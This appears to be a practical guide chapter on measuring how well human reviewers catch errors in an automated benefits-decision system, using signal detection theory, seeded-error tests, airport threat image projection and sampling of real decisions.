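Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight by treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal. If the reviewer intervenes on a wrong output, that is a hit, and if she lets it stand, that is a miss. Intervening on a correct output is a false alarm. Leaving a correct output alone is a correct rejection, because she rejects the idea that something is wrong.

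The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together reveal two things about her. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her threshold is how much evidence of an error she needs before she intervenes. The usual measures are:

> Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> Threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

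Suppose one clerk catches 60% of wrong decisions and changes 5% of correct ones, while another catches 84% and changes 18%. Both are about equally good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. The second catches more errors because they have a lower threshold for changing a decision (−0.04, compared with 0.70). Among 1,000 decisions of which 50 are wrong, the first clerk would correct 30 errors and wrongly change about 48 correct decisions, while the second would correct 42 and wrongly change 171.

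Staff responses to unfair outputs are harder to score than responses to a misread payslip, because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, testers can't tell whether an intervention corrected an unfair output or changed a fair one.

The distinction between sensitivity and threshold helps an office judge whether a measure worked as intended. Putting the payslip beside the income figure, giving reviewers more time and letting them practise on known errors should raise sensitivity. Removing the long justification form and protecting good-faith overrides should lower the threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a psychology paper, says people adjust their threshold to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. If managers blame a clerk only for false alarms, the clerk will therefore wait for stronger evidence. If hits and false alarms rise together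 after a training course, the course may have made clerks more suspicious without making them better at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) applied these measures to training that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. This imbalance could have simply taught analysts to answer "AI" more often, but their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their threshold moved by only 0.12, a change that could be due to chance. The seven real images were chosen for flaws such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is artificial.

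Screen design can matter too. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information extracted by an AI system. What they were told beforehand and how the information was presented during the task both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

### Why a better system can be harder to check

A system that makes fewer errors may leave reviewers with the difficult ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Three pairs showed the same person, and the other nine showed different people whom a commercial algorithm would have wrongly matched, three at each of three levels of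 strictness.

Volunteers accepted 8.5% of false matches at the loosest level and 21% at the strictest, and their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also failed to accept a third of genuine matches. At the strictest level, the share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold among four similarly accurate algorithms. An employer choosing between two similarly accurate systems could therefore ask which one makes errors its staff can spot.

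Reviewers catch a smaller share of false matches at the stricter setting, but far fewer remain after their review. At a setting that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, a million such comparisons produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who missed 8.5% would leave 85. At the stricter setting of one in 100,000, there are ten false matches, and reviewers who missed 21% would leave about two.

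Three quarters of the pairs in the study were false matches, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". The volunteers also did not see the algorithm's decision, and seeing it might have changed their answers. The general lesson still applies to the housing software, so after each major update the office should test reviewers on the errors the software makes now, because last year's result may overstate how well they catch those errors.

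### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test places known wrong outputs among reviewers' ordinary cases to see how many they catch. The housing office might run one as follows.

An experienced clerk who does not review claims builds 50 wrong decisions from closed files, changing every name, address and date. She takes the errors from the fault log and from successful appeals so that they resemble real ones. They include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and at least ten could lead to a family losing its home. The office will count those separately. She also builds 50 correct decisions, some of which look odd, to measure false alarms. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from a more demanding aim, which is for people to also leave good outputs alone and perform better with the system than either would alone. The test needs correct decisions to show whether staff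 achieve this second aim.

Test errors should appear only in invented cases, because a reviewer may miss an error planted in a real applicant's file. Each invented case needs a hidden marker that stops the software from sending letters, making payments or changing real records, and the organiser should test the marker on one case first. A careful reviewer may ring the applicant, so the telephone number in the file should reach the organiser. Four test cases a day for 25 working days would take up about 48 minutes of the reviewers' combined 24 hours of work each day. The office should send the reviewers four fewer real claims a day during the test, or they will review real claims more hastily.

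The office should tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not when it runs them or which cases are included. Supervisors should not know these details either, since they might warn the team or ease its workload that week. The person who marks the answers should see case numbers but not reviewers' names. Before the test, the office should also agree with staff that it will use the results to find faults in the arrangement, not to discipline individuals. With four reviewers, each sees only 12 or 13 of the errors, which is too few to judge anyone fairly.

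Suppose the reviewers notice 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. Another 50 errors of the same kind would probably give a different figure, so the office needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard one for a proportion:

> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 46% to 72%. If the office changes the screen and reviewers then notice 37 of 50 new errors, the improvement could easily be luck. Testing about four times as many errors would roughly halve the width of the range. If reviewers noticed 120 of 200, for example, the range would be 53% to 67%. These ranges are somewhat too narrow if reviewers differ a lot in ability, because the formula treats every answer as independent.

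The test can also measure noticing separately from overriding if reviewers mark each decision on screen as "looks right" or "may be wrong" before they confirm or change it. Suppose they marked 30 of the planted errors as doubtful but overrode only 15. An office that counted only overrides would report a catch rate of 30% and probably send all reviewers for training. The marks show that half of the errors reviewers noticed went uncorrected, for reasons other than a failure to notice them. Because that estimate is based on only 30 cases, its range is wide, from 33% to 67%.

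The office can estimate the other two probabilities from real records. To estimate the share of overrides that take effect, it can look up last month's overrides and count those still in place. To estimate the share of errors that reach a reviewer, it can check a random sample of all decisions, including those the software issued alone, and count how many of the wrong ones a person had opened.

Seeded errors have limits that a larger test does not remove. Staff may learn to recognise them, for example from a repeated surname or an unusually tidy file, and tell their colleagues. They may then get better at finding test cases without getting better at finding real errors. Reviewers may also be more alert than usual if planted errors are much more common than real ones. And an office can plant only errors it knows about, so even a perfect score does not show that staff would catch a fault nobody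 has discovered.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has used planted errors on a large scale. Screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags, but hardly ever see any. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of such an item into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it and that it is also used to identify screeners who detect too few threats.

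EDPS recommends the technique as a model for other kinds of oversight. The false threats appear at unpredictable times, and the screener finds out immediately whether she found or missed one. This feedback helps her learn, but in an office it would also teach reviewers to recognize test cases. The housing office should therefore withhold the answers until its first test ends, and could give them immediately in later practice exercises.

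Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the airport images contain visible flaws or show implausible situations, which could make the method less effective. A screener may respond to the poor editing without recognizing the knife.

Test results are also of little use unless someone collects and analyses them. In 2016 GAO, the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, found that in each year it examined, some airports had not sent their projection results to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Incompatible software prevented automatic uploads, which limited the TSA's use of the results to improve training. GAO also criticised the TSA's lack of analysis of the data it did have.

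A TSA body scanner marks a suspicious area on an outline of a passenger, and an officer has to find out what is there. GAO found that the TSA had measured the system's performance without including the officers' ability, and recommended measuring the scanner and officers together. An employer makes the same omission when it buys software for its accuracy and assumes that reviewers will correct its errors.

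The TSA also conducts covert tests, in which undercover staff try to get prohibited items past a checkpoint. These tests cover more of the process than a projected image does, because a bag that nobody examines also counts as a failure. The housing office could do something similar by submitting an invented claim at the front desk and following it to the end. But tests can be faulty. GAO reports that the TSA identified deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015.

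### Checking real decisions

Seeded tests don't reveal unknown errors, so the office should also check some real decisions, including some that reviewers overrode and some that they accepted.

Suppose reviewers handle 2,400 claims in a month, overriding the software's decision on 60 and confirming it on 2,340. Two experienced clerks decide all 60 overridden claims again, plus a random 200 of the confirmed ones, from the documents alone, without knowing what the software or the reviewer decided. They agree with 48 of the overrides and find ten errors among the 200 confirmed decisions. If the same 5% error rate applies to all confirmed decisions, reviewers missed about 117 errors. They therefore corrected 48 of roughly 165 errors, or 29%. Because the estimate depends on only ten errors found in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 43%.

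A second clerk's opinion can be wrong, especially if both clerks learned the job from the software. Where possible, the office should also check decisions against later events, such as appeals.

EDPS proposes regular external audits of both the software and the staff who use it. Auditors should examine how much staff rely on the system's outputs, whether they have enough time and information, and whether too many alerts are wearing them out. They should also consider whether staff should record their own judgement before seeing the system's.

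EDPS accepts sampling for systems that make too many decisions to check individually, but warns that it usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't protect people outside the sample. EDPS therefore wants samples that represent different groups of people, and closer checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An office that checks some kinds of decisions at a higher rate than others has to weight the errors it finds when it estimates the total. If it checks half of the overtime claims and one in 20 of the other claims, each error found in an overtime claim counts as two, and each error found in another claim counts as 20.

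EDPS also describes having two people judge the same case without knowing each other's answer. This can help estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a batch, a colleague finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The colleague found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If her 18 are also 60% of all the errors in the batch, the total is 30. Together they found 26, so both missed 4. The real total is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss an error that the screen hides.

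### Asking staff whether they can disagree

Records show that a clerk confirmed a doubtful decision, but not why. The EDPS wants auditors to examine whether an organisation's culture encourages people to challenge the system. A 15-minute interview is a simple way to start.

Questions about recent events work better than "Do you feel free to disagree?", because the safe answer to that is yes. The interviewer can ask the reviewer when she last thought a decision was wrong, what she did and what happened afterwards. The interviewer can also ask which errors she no longer bothers to correct, and whether anyone has mentioned her override rate to her. Her manager should not conduct the interview. In a team of four, an anonymous quotation is easy to trace, so the interviewer should report the obstacles but not the individual stories. People who have recently left the team may speak more openly.

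Interviews can mislead, since a contented reviewer may still miss many errors, and one who is unhappy about a dispute over shifts may blame the software. Interviews are most useful for explaining a pattern the office has already found in its figures.

### Warning signs and what to check next

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, but a sample of accepted decisions contains many errors | Missing information, too little time or fear of blame | Compare "may be wrong" marks with overrides, then interview reviewers |
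| Overrides fall suddenly | A repair that worked, or a new target or complaint from a manager | Look in the fault log, and ask what managers told staff that week |
| Overrides rise suddenly | A new fault, or reviewers with a lower threshold | Decide a sample of the overridden claims again, grouped by reason and reviewer |
| Reviewers mark decisions as doubtful but confirm them | A long form, slow approvals or penalties for mistakes | Time both choices, and ask what happened after the last override |
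| Hits and false alarms both rise after training | The course made staff suspicious but no better at spotting errors | Calculate sensitivity, and add practice with correct cases that look odd |
| All reviewers miss the same planted error | The screen hides the evidence, or nobody told them about the fault | Try to find the error using a reviewer's login |
| One reviewer misses more than the others | Chance, harder cases or a gap in training | Compare caseloads and add test cases before drawing a conclusion |
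| Staff catch planted errors but miss real ones | The test is too easy, or staff recognise it | Ask which cases they took for tests, and build new ones from recent appeals |
| Reviews take less time than opening the documents | Too many cases or a speed target | Check which documents reviewers opened, and measure the queue |
| Overridden decisions change back | An automatic update or a manager's intervention | Follow ten overrides through the records to the payment |
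| Many appeals succeed against decisions that reviewers confirmed | Missed errors, or new evidence from applicants | Separate the appeals that relied on new evidence from the rest |
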